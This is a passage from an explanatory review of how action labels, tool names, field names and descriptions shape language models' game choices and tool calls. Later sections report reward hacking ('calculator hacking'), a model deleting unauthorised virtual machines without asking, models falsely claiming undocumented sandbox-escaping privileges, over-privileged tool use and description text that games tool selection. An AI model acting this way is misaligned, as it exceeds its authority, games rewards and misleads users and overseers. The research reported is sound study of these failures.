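| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 47% |

The drop ranges from 28 to 64 percentage points, but each figure comes from only three to five runs, and the results with shapes varied widely between them. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had the models always give their most probable answer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B chose Circle in every round, just as they had chosen Cooperate. Circle probably replaced Cooperate as the first option in the list, so a preference for the first option could have hidden part of the label's effect.

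The researchers also applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B. This method estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In all four versions of the game with the usual labels, the probability of cooperating rose to about 0.95 just before the last layer and then fell. This late rise disappeared when the labels were Circle and Square. The rise also appeared in an earlier version of the measurement on the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the model probably learned to associate the word with the choice from ordinary text.

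These results show that changing only the label can change a model's choice. They aren't examples of stretching, because the rules allow both actions, and in a repeated game two players who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting.

The models also had no chance to reason before answering. On the standard named game, reasoning step by step brought the three larger models much closer to mutual defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't repeat the label comparison with reasoning allowed, so the labels could have a smaller effect on models that reason first.

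### Changes of label and changes of story

A new story around a game can also alter a model's choices, and it's easy to mistake this for an effect of the labels. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define when two descriptions present the same game. In slightly shortened notation:

$$u_i^f\big(\ell_1(a_1),\ell_2(a_2)\big)=u_i(a_1,a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two players' actions, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ rename them, and $u_i$ and $u_i^f$ are player $i$'s payoffs before and after the change. The condition holds if every combination of actions gives each player the same payoff as before. A new label and a new story can both satisfy this condition, so an experiment has to vary the label and the story separately.

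Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the story but labelled the options C and D throughout. According to rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read from the published charts, GPT-4 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the players were chief executives at a business meeting, but it cooperated in 98.7 percent of 300 trials when they were friends seeking a compromise. The labels can't explain this difference. GPT-4 often justified its choice by the value of a long friendship, even though the game's description ruled out such considerations.

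Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that the game's description affected Llama-3-8B. With the labels Cooperate and Defect throughout, the model cooperated in 3 percent of rounds when the prompt presented the game as the prisoner's dilemma and in 51 percent when it described a neutral task with the same payoffs. An experimenter who changed the labels and the description together could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the labels.

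More recent models can be less sensitive to wording. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard, a moral and a risk-focused description of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. The largest difference in cooperation between descriptions was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 3.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study had no condition with neutral labels, so it can't separate the effect of the action names from that of the surrounding text.

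In the support desk example, the rest of the prompt corresponds to the story. If the developers described the desk as an emergency response team, a model might mark more tickets "critical" even though the label and its definition stayed the same.

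## Names of tools, parameters and fields

Developers name tools, their parameters and permitted values such as "critical". Suppose the support desk renames freeze_account to secure_account and keeps the description, "blocks outgoing payments only". The new name could change which tool the model chooses when another tool does the same job. It could change how the model fills in the fields; for example, the model might write a longer reason for the freeze. It could also change what the model takes the tool to do, so that the model wrongly tells a customer that the stranger in their account can no longer log in.

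Only this last error is stretching, because the specification excludes it. Most experiments on names measure which tool a model chooses or how accurately it fills in the fields. They show that names influence models, but few test whether a model follows a name when it conflicts with the specification.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

Li and colleagues tested how models choose between tools by changing one thing at a time. They used 50 requests for each of five tasks: sending an email, looking up the weather, placing an order, reporting a software issue and proposing a code change. Each request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. Apart from a random two-letter tag, the tools differed only in the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameters. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had extended reasoning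 off or at its lowest setting, and no tool ran.

Models tend to pick whichever tool comes first in a list, so the researchers rotated the order and estimated both effects together:

$$\Pr(Y=i)=\frac{\exp(\beta x_i+\gamma_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\beta x_j+\gamma_j)}$$

Here $Y$ is the position of the chosen tool among $m$ tools. The term $x_i$ is 1 if the tool at position $i$ has the more common name or parameters, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the model prefers that version, and $\gamma_i$ measures the advantage of position $i$ over the last position. Dividing each tool's score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

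Suppose one of three tools has the preferred version and position makes no difference. If $\beta$ is zero, the model chooses that tool one time in three. The share rises to 69 percent at $\beta = 1.48$, the median size of the statistically clear effects for server names, and to 96 percent at $\beta = 3.82$, the median for parameters.

Tool names had less influence. Only 6 of 29 estimates were clearly different from zero, and they ranged from 0.54 to 1.98. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name (place_order or create_order), all five models picked whichever was listed first in at least 92 percent of trials.

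Tool names may still matter, because the pairs were near-synonyms and gave a model little reason to prefer either name. The two largest clear effects came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which preferred send_email to send_gmail. The description mentioned only email, so "gmail" suggested a restriction to one company's service that the description didn't contain. No model had a clear preference between create_issue and create_github_issue, where the description already mentioned GitHub. These results suggest that a name matters more when it adds something the description leaves out, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

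### When a field's name suggests the wrong input

Parameters had stronger effects, partly because of their structure. Models usually preferred several separate fields to one field that grouped the same information. Field names also mattered. All five models preferred a weather tool with a field called `location` to one with a field called `input`. Both descriptions mentioned a location, so a reader could easily work out what to enter in either field.

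The clearest result came from two email tools that differed in the name of one field. When Li and colleagues renamed "to" as "recipient_id", models chose the renamed tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When they renamed it "receiver", the share was 35 to 51 percent, not far from an even split. The difference is probably because "recipient_id" sounds like a database code, while the requests supplied an email address. A match between the field's name and the request can't explain it, since the requests never contained the word "receiver".

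If so, the name changed how the models interpreted the tool's requirements. This is close to stretching, but the error goes in the opposite direction, because the models avoided a tool that would have worked. The field accepted any text. The specification also contributed to the error, since neither field had a description, and a careful programmer might have read recipient_id the same way.

Adding the same descriptions to the corresponding fields of both tools largely removed the effect of the field name. Models chose the tool with "to" in about 90 to 99 percent of trials without the descriptions and in 50 to 60 percent with them.

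Many real tools have little explanation. Of the 169 send_email tools in Li and colleagues' collection, only 18.3 percent have descriptions that explain both the parameters and the return values. The most common set of parameters appears in 14.8 percent of the 169.

A misleading field name can also lead models to choose the wrong tool. In another test, only one of two email tools had a field for sending a copy to someone else. When the request called for a copy and both tools had a "to" field, all five models chose the right tool in every valid trial. After that tool's "to" field was renamed recipient_id, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus still chose it every time, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 53 to 67 percent of trials. In the rest, they used the tool that couldn't send the copy. That choice is defensible from the text alone, because a recipient_id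 field might reject an email address, and the model has nothing else to enter.

### Names against descriptions

According to Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, descriptions influence a model's choice most and parameters least. They assembled ten groups of five real online services, with 100 requests per group that any of its five services could handle. They then replaced parts of the text with random characters, or swapped them between tools, and measured how far the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 moved:

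$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert P_i-P'_i\rvert$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$ before the change, $P'_i$ is its share afterwards, and $K$ is the number of tools. The result, called the total variation distance, is the share of choices that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If two tools split the choices 60 to 40 before the change and 15 to 85 afterwards, the distance is 0.45.

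For Gemini, scrambling both tool and parameter descriptions produced an average distance of 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description produced 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools produced 0.34. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect.

This seems to contradict the finding that parameters matter most, but the studies changed different things. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, changed only descriptions, so their results can't rank descriptions against names at all:

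| Study | Tool names | Tool descriptions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One sensible name replaced another | A fuller text replaced a brief one | New names or a new structure |
| Blankenstein and colleagues | Random strings or other tools' names | Random text or another tool's text | Random text in descriptions, with names intact |
| Faghih and colleagues | No difference except a final digit | Additions and rewrites | No change |

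Blankenstein and colleagues did not change the parameters' names or structure, which had a strong effect in the newer study. Even the brief descriptions in the newer study told the model what the tool did, whereas random text removes that information. Both studies found that changing a tool's name has a weak and inconsistent effect on the choice between tools that do the same job.

Information about what a tool does only partly explains which tools models choose. Blankenstein and colleagues used seven features, such as how closely a tool's description matched the requests, to try to predict how often models chose each tool. The features explained less than 40 percent of the variation for every model. When the researchers scrambled the names and all the descriptions, choices became more uneven, even though the models had less basis for preferring any tool.

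Familiarity may account for some of these preferences. After Qwen3-8B was trained further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service, that service's share of the model's choices within its group rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. The training text repeated both the service's name and its description, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Descriptions can also change a model's choice without adding any information about what a tool does. Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description, calling it the most effective tool for its purpose and urging models to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent. When the description instead claimed that the tool was "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used the edited copy more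 than four times as often as the original, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often.

These effects are large, but they concern only which copy the model called. Both copies did the same thing, so choosing the advertised copy didn't stretch the meaning of its name.

### Replacing names with numbers

Removing names is another way to test how much models rely on them. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) replaced tool names with labels such as FUNC_12 and parameter names with labels such as ARG_1, but kept the descriptions. It tested agents on questions about real databases, using three collections of tools. The agents call one tool at a time and read its result before deciding on the next step.

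In one collection, every question needed a single, highly specific tool. A typical description was "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", so a model could recognise the right tool without its name. Replacing the tool names with neutral ones lowered the agents' performance on this collection by only about 3 percent.

In the other two collections, the agents' success rate fell to nearly zero, but it was already low. With the original names, the best agents completed only 15 percent of tasks in one collection and 17 percent in the other. The tools in these collections did general jobs, such as filtering or sorting a table, and a question needed almost three calls on average. Elder and colleagues suggest that the general descriptions were harder to interpret. Needing several calls may also have contributed, because an agent that confuses two numbered tools at any step could get the final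 answer wrong.

The original names described the tools accurately, so the experiment measures how much the names helped. It doesn't test whether a misleading name would override a clear description. It does reveal a difficulty with using neutral names to detect stretching. If the support desk replaces "critical" with K7 and angry customers' tickets no longer get top priority, the cause may be that the model has failed to connect K7 with its definition. The developers therefore need to check that it still uses K7 for real outages.

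### Training with random names

In 2024, small models trained to call tools often did well on one benchmark and badly on another. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) attributed much of this to names. Suppose a model learns from examples in which `fetch_data` retrieves user records from a database. In a new application, a tool with the same name retrieves data from an outside service, but the model still calls it for user records. If the new tool's description rules out that use, the error is stretching, even though the model learned the misleading meaning from its tool training rather than from ordinary English.

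In their other example, a model has learned to enter a number of seconds in a field called timeout, but the new tool requires text such as "10s". If the model enters 10, it has understood what the field is for but used the wrong format. Lin and colleagues offer both examples as illustrations, not as errors they recorded.

The performance of xLAM-1B, a small model trained for tool use, dropped sharply when the tools' names and parameters were replaced with random strings, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

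To fix this, they used random strings during training too. For each masked example, a program replaced the names of the tools and parameters and changed the correct answer to match. It also randomised the parameters' default values and added them to the descriptions. For example, freeze_account might appear as qX7b in one example and m2Lp in another, so a model could learn to choose it only from its description. Mishra and colleagues later found that labels became harder to redefine when they kept the same meaning throughout the fine-tuning data. Randomising the names removes a likely cause of that problem.

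The researchers also added 7,500 examples in which no available tool was suitable and the correct response was to call nothing. The fairest test of the whole method compares two models built on DeepSeek's coding models. One, xLAM-7B, learned from the original examples, and the other from the masked and added ones. The scores are F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, for choosing the right tool and filling in its fields:

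| Benchmark | Original examples | Masked and added examples |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 80.69 | 75.18 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 64.24 | 60.04 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 58.96 | 62.95 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.87 | 93.20 |
| Nexus Raven | 57.50 | 83.35 |
| Average | 67.65 | 74.94 |

The average rose by about seven points, but both API-Bank scores fell. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the random names from that of the added examples. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues varied only the share of training examples with random names. A larger share slowed learning on the benchmark that supplied the training data but improved results on a different one, so the random names probably contributed to the gain. The benchmarks measure whether calls are correct, not what a model would tell a user about a tool, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from less stretching.

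### The field name comes before the value

A field's name can also affect what a model writes in it. In JSON, the name comes before the value, so a model setting a ticket's priority writes "priority" first, and that word then helps determine which value it chooses. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this, because it only removes values that aren't permitted, and the name can still change how the model ranks the rest.

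Le measured the effect of keys on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. Models had to return a JSON object with one field for reasoning and another for the answer. The reasoning field had either the short key "steps" or a key that was a complete instruction: "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le could change the key in the schema shown in the prompt, in the output that constrained decoding forced the model to produce, or in both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models:

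| Model | "steps" in both | Instruction in output only | Instruction in prompt only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 |

Changing only the key in the output raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by almost 8 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12. The Llama model did worse only when its prompt still showed the old key, so the mismatch between prompt and output may have caused the drop, though the same mismatch didn't lower Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy.

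In ordinary use, the prompt and the mask usually come from the same schema, so the last column is the most realistic. Six of the seven models scored higher with the instruction in both the prompt and the mask than with "steps" in both. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.06 to 73.09.

The effect of the output key also depended on how the model picked its tokens. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on reasoning gained about 6 points of accuracy from the new key when it always chose the most probable token. When Le introduced some randomness, the same change lowered its accuracy by 13 points. On a harder set of math problems, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

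These results concern how a model fills in a field. The longer key's wording included a request for more reasoning, but the field's purpose was the same under both keys. All seven models were small by 2026 standards, and Le didn't test enums or replace one short, ordinary key with another, so the size of the effect on a field such as "priority" is unknown.

Such an effect could still contribute to stretching. Suppose the support desk renamed the "priority" field "urgency" but left the definition of "critical" unchanged. An angry customer's message about a wrong invoice may well sound urgent. If the model then marked more of these tickets "critical", the new field name would have helped to stretch the meaning of "critical".

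## Calling a tool for a job it was not specified for

In most of the experiments on names, at least one tool could do the job. A model has more reason to stretch a label when none can. Suppose a customer asks the support desk to refund a fee. The desk has no refund tool, but it has transfer_funds, which "moves money between a customer's own accounts". The tool needs an account and an amount, and the message contains both. In ordinary English a refund is a transfer of money, so the model makes the call. This moves money from the customer's savings to another of their own accounts, and the fee is not refunded.

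### A Nintendo tool for a PlayStation question

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when a tool doesn't fit the request. In its main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool is check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale, which takes a game's title and a region. The model should tell the user that it can't check PlayStation prices. Instead it calls the tool with the game's title and "Canada", which can only return an answer about the wrong shop.

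Earlier tests of this kind usually paired each request with a random tool. A model could pass them without considering what the tool was for, because a random tool's parameters rarely match the details in the request. Liu and colleagues therefore separated a tool's purpose from the fit of its parameters, which they call structural alignment:

$$b_{t,q}=\mathbf{1}\big[A_q\cong P_t\big]$$

Here $A_q$ is the set of details in request $q$, and $P_t$ is the set of parameters of tool $t$. $b_{t,q}$ is one if every detail fits its own parameter and no parameter is left empty, and zero otherwise. The PlayStation question scores one with the Nintendo tool, although the tool can't answer it.

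To build more such cases, the researchers took tools from two existing benchmarks and replaced the specific thing each tool handled with a blank, making templates such as "check [game platform] game on sale". Filling the blank with Nintendo Switch, PlayStation or Xbox produced sibling tools with identical parameters but different jobs. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with one of the tool's siblings. The 101 templates, with ten pairs of siblings each and five requests per pair, produced 5,050 items. Each item offered only the wrong tool, so any call was an error.

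They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. They also made harder versions by adding up to four parameters to each tool, with requests that supplied the extra values. These are the percentages of items on which each model began a tool call:

| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool, four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.04 | 89.76 |
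| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.26 | 83.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.86 | 90.44 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.67 | 71.47 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.51 | 39.98 |

A developer who tested Qwen3-14B only with random tools would expect a wrong call about once in 2,500 requests. With sibling tools, the model made a wrong call in more than 40% of requests.

### Changing one parameter

A sibling tool is closer to the request in both subject and parameters, so either could explain the jump from the first column to the second. To isolate the effect of the parameters, Liu and colleagues kept the request and the tool's name the same and changed one parameter. They used the version with one extra parameter per tool, but the change is easiest to see in the original example. Removing "region" leaves no parameter for "Canadian". Adding a parameter for whether to include downloadable extras creates a field that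 the user said nothing about. Replacing "region" with the new parameter creates both problems.

| Model | All parameters fit | One added | One removed | One substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.44 | 52.85 | 33.80 | 32.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.43 | 46.20 | 26.08 | 23.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.40 | 50.24 | 35.27 | 29.90 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 54.73 | 30.12 | 35.52 | 28.44 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 18.46 | 2.67 | 8.16 | 3.15 |

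Substituting one parameter roughly halved the wrong calls in four models and cut them by 83 percent in the fifth. Since the tool still had the same name and did the same wrong job, the fit of the parameters must have caused many of the errors, but it may not have caused all of them. After the substitution, four of the models still made wrong calls on 23 to 32 percent of the items, far more than with random tools. This could be because the remaining parameters still fitted or because the tool was still about the right kind of thing, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

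Liu and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that models call whichever tool's text most resembles the request. One request was for hiking shoes for a man whose feet roll inwards, while the tool recommended sandals by foot condition and gender. The researchers deleted the gender parameter and wrote "male sandals" into the description instead. Changes like this made the tool's text more similar to the request but left the model with fewer fields to fill. When they moved four parameters into the description, Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong calls fell from 89.76 to 65.11 percent.

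Extended reasoning lowered the rate on a smaller set of items, but only from 47.2 to 30.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8 to 29.2 percent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-32B, though larger, made wrong calls on 62.22 percent of the items with one extra parameter, the highest rate of the four Qwen models. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the study included no frontier model, so the best current systems may have much lower rates.

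### Two competing pathways

The researchers then looked inside the models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and an attention weight sets how much information passes along a particular connection. Liu and colleagues first measured how strongly a model leaned towards a call:

$$m(x)=\log P(\text{call}\mid x)-\max_{w\in R}\log P(w\mid x)$$

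Here $x$ is the input, $P(\text{call}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model opens a tool call, and $R$ is a short list of words with which it usually begins a refusal, such as "I" and "It". They then estimated how much $m$ would change if an attention weight $\alpha$ were zero:

$$I(\alpha)=m(x)-m(x\mid\alpha=0)$$

A large positive result means the connection pushes the model towards a call. To find connections that push it towards a refusal, they reversed the sign of $m$.

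Some connections matter for any decision about a tool, so the researchers compared each case with an altered version in which the model decided differently. They assigned a connection to the structural pathway if it drove wrong calls and mattered less when a substituted parameter made the model refuse. They assigned it to the semantic pathway if it drove refusals and mattered less when the right tool replaced the wrong one.

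Strengthening or weakening these pathways changed what the models did. On 500 test cases, Qwen3-8B made a wrong call 53 percent of the time without intervention. Doubling the attention weights in its semantic pathway reduced this to zero, and switching them off raised it to 100 percent. For the structural pathway, doubling the weights raised the rate to 95 percent, and switching them off lowered it to 10 percent. So the model had information about the tool's purpose even when it made the wrong call, but the fit of the parameters often outweighed it. It is unclear from the experiment whether the semantic pathway depends on the tool's name or its description, because replacing the wrong tool with the right one changed both.

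To reduce wrong calls, Liu and colleagues moderately strengthened the semantic pathway and weakened the structural one. They chose the settings on one group of tools and tested them on another. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 30.39 to 4.29 percent on the original items, and from 82.44 to 11.12 percent with four extra parameters. Its scores on ordinary tool use changed by only four points, falling for single calls and rising for several calls at once.

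Instructions did much less. Telling the model to point out when no tool was suitable lowered the two rates only to 19.90 and 66.20 percent. Showing it a complete example of a correct refusal, including the tool's definition, raised the first rate to 63.71 percent. Fine-tuning on refusals worked best, at 1.41 and 4.39 percent, although the training and test items were of the same kind. Both the correction and this fine-tuning require access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model usually don't have.

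### Where the comparison with word extension fails

The wrong call to the Nintendo tool resembles a child's mistake of calling a horse "dog", which applies a familiar label to a neighbouring category. PlayStation and Nintendo Switch are both game platforms, just as horses and dogs are both animals, and in each case the right label may be missing. The pairing of details with parameters also resembles Gentner's account of analogy, in which people match the parts of two situations one to one.

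But the ordinary meaning of "Nintendo Switch" excludes PlayStation as clearly as the specification does, so the call isn't stretching in the strict sense, even though it looks the same in a log. The refund is different, because "transfer" in ordinary English covers giving money back.

The effect of extra parameters is also hard to explain by word meaning. Asking for a game's edition as well as its region doesn't make "PlayStation" any closer in meaning to "Nintendo", yet wrong calls more than doubled as the number of matching parameters grew. Unlike the child, the model also has the words to give the correct answer, "I can't check PlayStation prices". Some part of its training may have made it too likely to call tools, but Liu and colleagues did not determine the source of the bias.

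A developer can find out how much the word "transfer" contributes to a model's misuse of transfer_funds by giving the tool a neutral name. Offering a suitable tool alongside the unsuitable one would also help, much as psychologists show a child a dog and a cow together.

### Substitutes for a blocked tool

Agents with many tools seem much better at rejecting a tool that almost fits. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team with the same first two surnames) gave ten models 327 retail tasks in an environment with 1,665 tools. The agents had to search for tools and combine at least five calls to reach an answer. In some runs, the researchers blocked tools needed for one route to the solution and replaced them with substitutes, but always left at least one other route open.

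There are three kinds of substitute for a tool such as get_refund_status, which needs an order number. The first returns an error message. The second returns a wrong value without warning, such as a refund status of "tuna". The third is a real tool for a related job, such as get_order_status, which needs the same order number. This third kind is close to the Nintendo case because the tool is related to the right one and its parameter fits.

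The agents hardly ever called the misleading tools. In runs that mixed the three kinds of substitute, misleading tools made up at most 3 percent of the substitutes called by any of the four models examined. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B never called one. The figure is a share of the substitutes called, not the probability of calling a misleading tool when it appears, so it isn't directly comparable with the 41.86 percent in the earlier study. The agents also had alternatives, and the kind of information each tool returned was declared, so an agent could see that get_order_status didn't return a refund status.

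Silent failures did far more damage than failures that produced an error message. When a tool returned a wrong value without warning, the four models passed it on to a later tool 42.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 55.9 percent of the time. They never passed on an error message. These agents weren't stretching a label, because the tool's name and description matched the request and only its behaviour was wrong.

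Blocking also made the tasks much harder. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 percent of them without blocking, but 11.36 percent when only the longest route remained. So an agent can avoid the misleading tool and still fail, because it doesn't find another way to the answer.

### Permissions that the documentation doesn't grant

A model can also choose a suitable tool but assume that the tool does more than its specification states. Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLPERM* with six invented tools. The documentation for one, run_code, listed only one parameter, the code to run. The researchers also defined parameters that the documentation left out, including one that would switch off the sandbox, the sealed environment that keeps the code away from other files.

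One prompt is a request to run code outside the sandbox. Llama-3.1-8B made a call with only the documented parameter, which would run the code inside the sandbox, but told the user that the code would run outside it. A program that checks the call would find no error. The support desk's model makes the same kind of mistake when it freezes outgoing payments and tells the customer that the account is secure.

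Across 16 models and 768 test cases, Alam and colleagues found a risky undocumented parameter in only six calls (0.78 percent), but they counted a claim to some undocumented privilege in 65.95 percent of responses. The rate of such claims was 100 percent for run_code and zero for a weather tool, which served as the control. A stricter prompt, which told models to use only documented parameters and to say when a task was impossible, did not lower the rate, which was 67.3 percent compared with 64.6 percent under the original prompt.

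These figures don't measure how often models assume permissions on their own. The original prompt told them that if a task needed a capability the tool didn't document, they should "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway". Several requests asked outright for the forbidden act, such as secretly sending someone a copy of a chat. The scoring may also have counted some refusals as claims. A program first looked for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", which a model could also use when refusing, and GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the response really claimed the privilege. Errors by GPT-4o-mini could help explain why the stricter prompt made no improvement. The tools had no working software behind them, so nobody could check the claims against what the code did.

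Word meaning explains little of this. Nothing in "run code" suggests leaving a sandbox, so the idea must have come from the request and the instruction to try anyway. Word meaning may explain more about manage_files, because managing files ordinarily includes deleting them, and two of the six undocumented parameters appeared in calls to this tool. But two calls are too few to establish a cause, and the requests themselves mentioned deletion.

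### A browser used as a calculator

In other cases a model uses a tool for an odd purpose because training has rewarded it for using the tool. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator after training had rewarded superficial use of the web. That reward can explain the behaviour, but the tool's name can't, because "browser" doesn't mean anything like "calculator" in ordinary English. Rewarding a model for opening the browser makes it more likely to open it for a sum it could do without the web, and this would probably still happen if the tool were called func_17.

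Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the behaviour "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To forecast how often later models would do it, they replayed real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate after release was 35.2.

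OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a similar simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed the simulation by then, but the earlier forecast for this behaviour was about 21 times too low, so a result of zero is only weak evidence that the behaviour has disappeared.

### The wrong virtual machines

The same system card describes a more damaging substitution. A user at OpenAI authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the published summary calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost.

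This case differs from the Nintendo call, although in both the model couldn't find what it needed and used something close to it. The machine names were identifiers, so "Machine 2" has no ordinary meaning that could extend to machine 6. The model used the deletion commands for their proper purpose, but on the wrong target. It had detected that its search failed, so it had not simply misread a name.

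OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its permissive reading of instructions, in which it assumes an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. The company suspects that greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort contributes, and it describes the overall rate as low. This explanation concerns the model's goal and its understanding of its authority, not its interpretation of a word. A rule that the program may delete only the three listed targets would have prevented the machines from being deleted, while clearer labels probably would not have.

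### When repurposing is the right answer

People sometimes want a thing used for a job it wasn't made for. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, gave ten models about 14,000 household problems in which the best solution is an unusual use of an object. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is hard and sharp. The models saw a list of objects, with the physical properties of every part, and had to choose an object and the part to use.

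On average, the models picked the right object 51 percent of the time, and the right object and part only 19 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B did best on both measures, at 62 and 26 percent. GPT-5.2 picked the right object and part in 18 percent of the tasks, although it was better at explaining how to use them once it had chosen correctly. The scoring accepts only one answer, so other workable solutions count as wrong. More natural and common ways of repurposing an object were easier for the models to find.

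A person who cuts open a box with a key is being resourceful. They have noticed that metal with a sharp edge cuts cardboard. They haven't misunderstood the word "key", which doesn't suggest cutting. No specification forbids this use, and anyone can inspect the key before using it.

A model can't inspect the code behind a software tool, so it has to rely on the description. It can still be resourceful within that description. For example, the specification for archive_ticket covers erasing a customer's passport scan, so using it that way is unusual but isn't stretching. Using transfer_funds for a refund may look just as inventive, but it is stretching because the tool's description rules it out.

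### More power than the task needs

A model may also choose a tool that can do the job but has far more power than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. A tool that reads only the calendar could answer it, but so could one with access to the whole workspace, including emails and files.

The study tested 11 models on 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools, three of limited power and three more powerful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 (itself one of the 11) and human reviewers had checked that any one of the six could complete the task. Models sometimes used a more powerful tool before they had tried all the limited ones. The rate ranged from under 10 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B.

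Many of these choices followed temporary failures, such as a lost connection, that the researchers introduced on purpose. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one limited tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The failures had nothing to do with the tools' permissions, so using a more powerful tool would not fix them.

Either tool would give the correct calendar answer, and the workspace tool's specification covers reading a calendar. The model has therefore not stretched a label, though it has exposed the user's emails unnecessarily. The two errors also need different tests. To detect stretching, a developer has to include requests that no tool can fulfil, but to detect an overly powerful choice of tool, they need requests that a weaker one could handle.

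## The argument that label errors follow the extension of word meaning

The ordinary meaning of a label could explain a refund sent through transfer_funds, but not a PlayStation question sent to a Nintendo tool. The claim that stretched labels follow the known patterns of sense extension therefore needs an argument, which has three premises:

1. A word used as a label keeps its ordinary senses for the model, even when the specification defines it.
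2. When a case falls outside the specification, the model picks the label whose senses are nearest to that case.
3. What counts as near for the model is what counts as near when people extend a word.

If all three premises are true, stretched labels should show widening, metonymy, metaphor and chaining, and a label's dictionary entry should help predict its errors. For the furious customer with the wrong invoice, the first premise implies that "critical" can still mean "serious" to the model, although the developers reserve it for a total outage. The second implies that the model picks "critical" because the message is closer to that sense than to "low", "normal" or "high". The third implies that this is the same step a person takes in calling the situation critical.

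Each premise can fail separately. If the first fails, the model would apply the definition. If only the second fails, something other than word meaning determines which label the model picks. If only the third fails, the errors depend on meaning, but studies of human language don't predict them well.

### Whether the ordinary sense survives

The first premise is compatible with Wu and Xiao's finding that the best model they tested almost always followed an explicit redefinition, because a model can follow a definition and still have the ordinary sense available. It needs that sense to understand its users. Without the ordinary meaning of "critical", for example, it would misread a customer who writes that their father is in a critical condition. The dispute is therefore about whether the ordinary sense still influences which label a model chooses once it has a definition.

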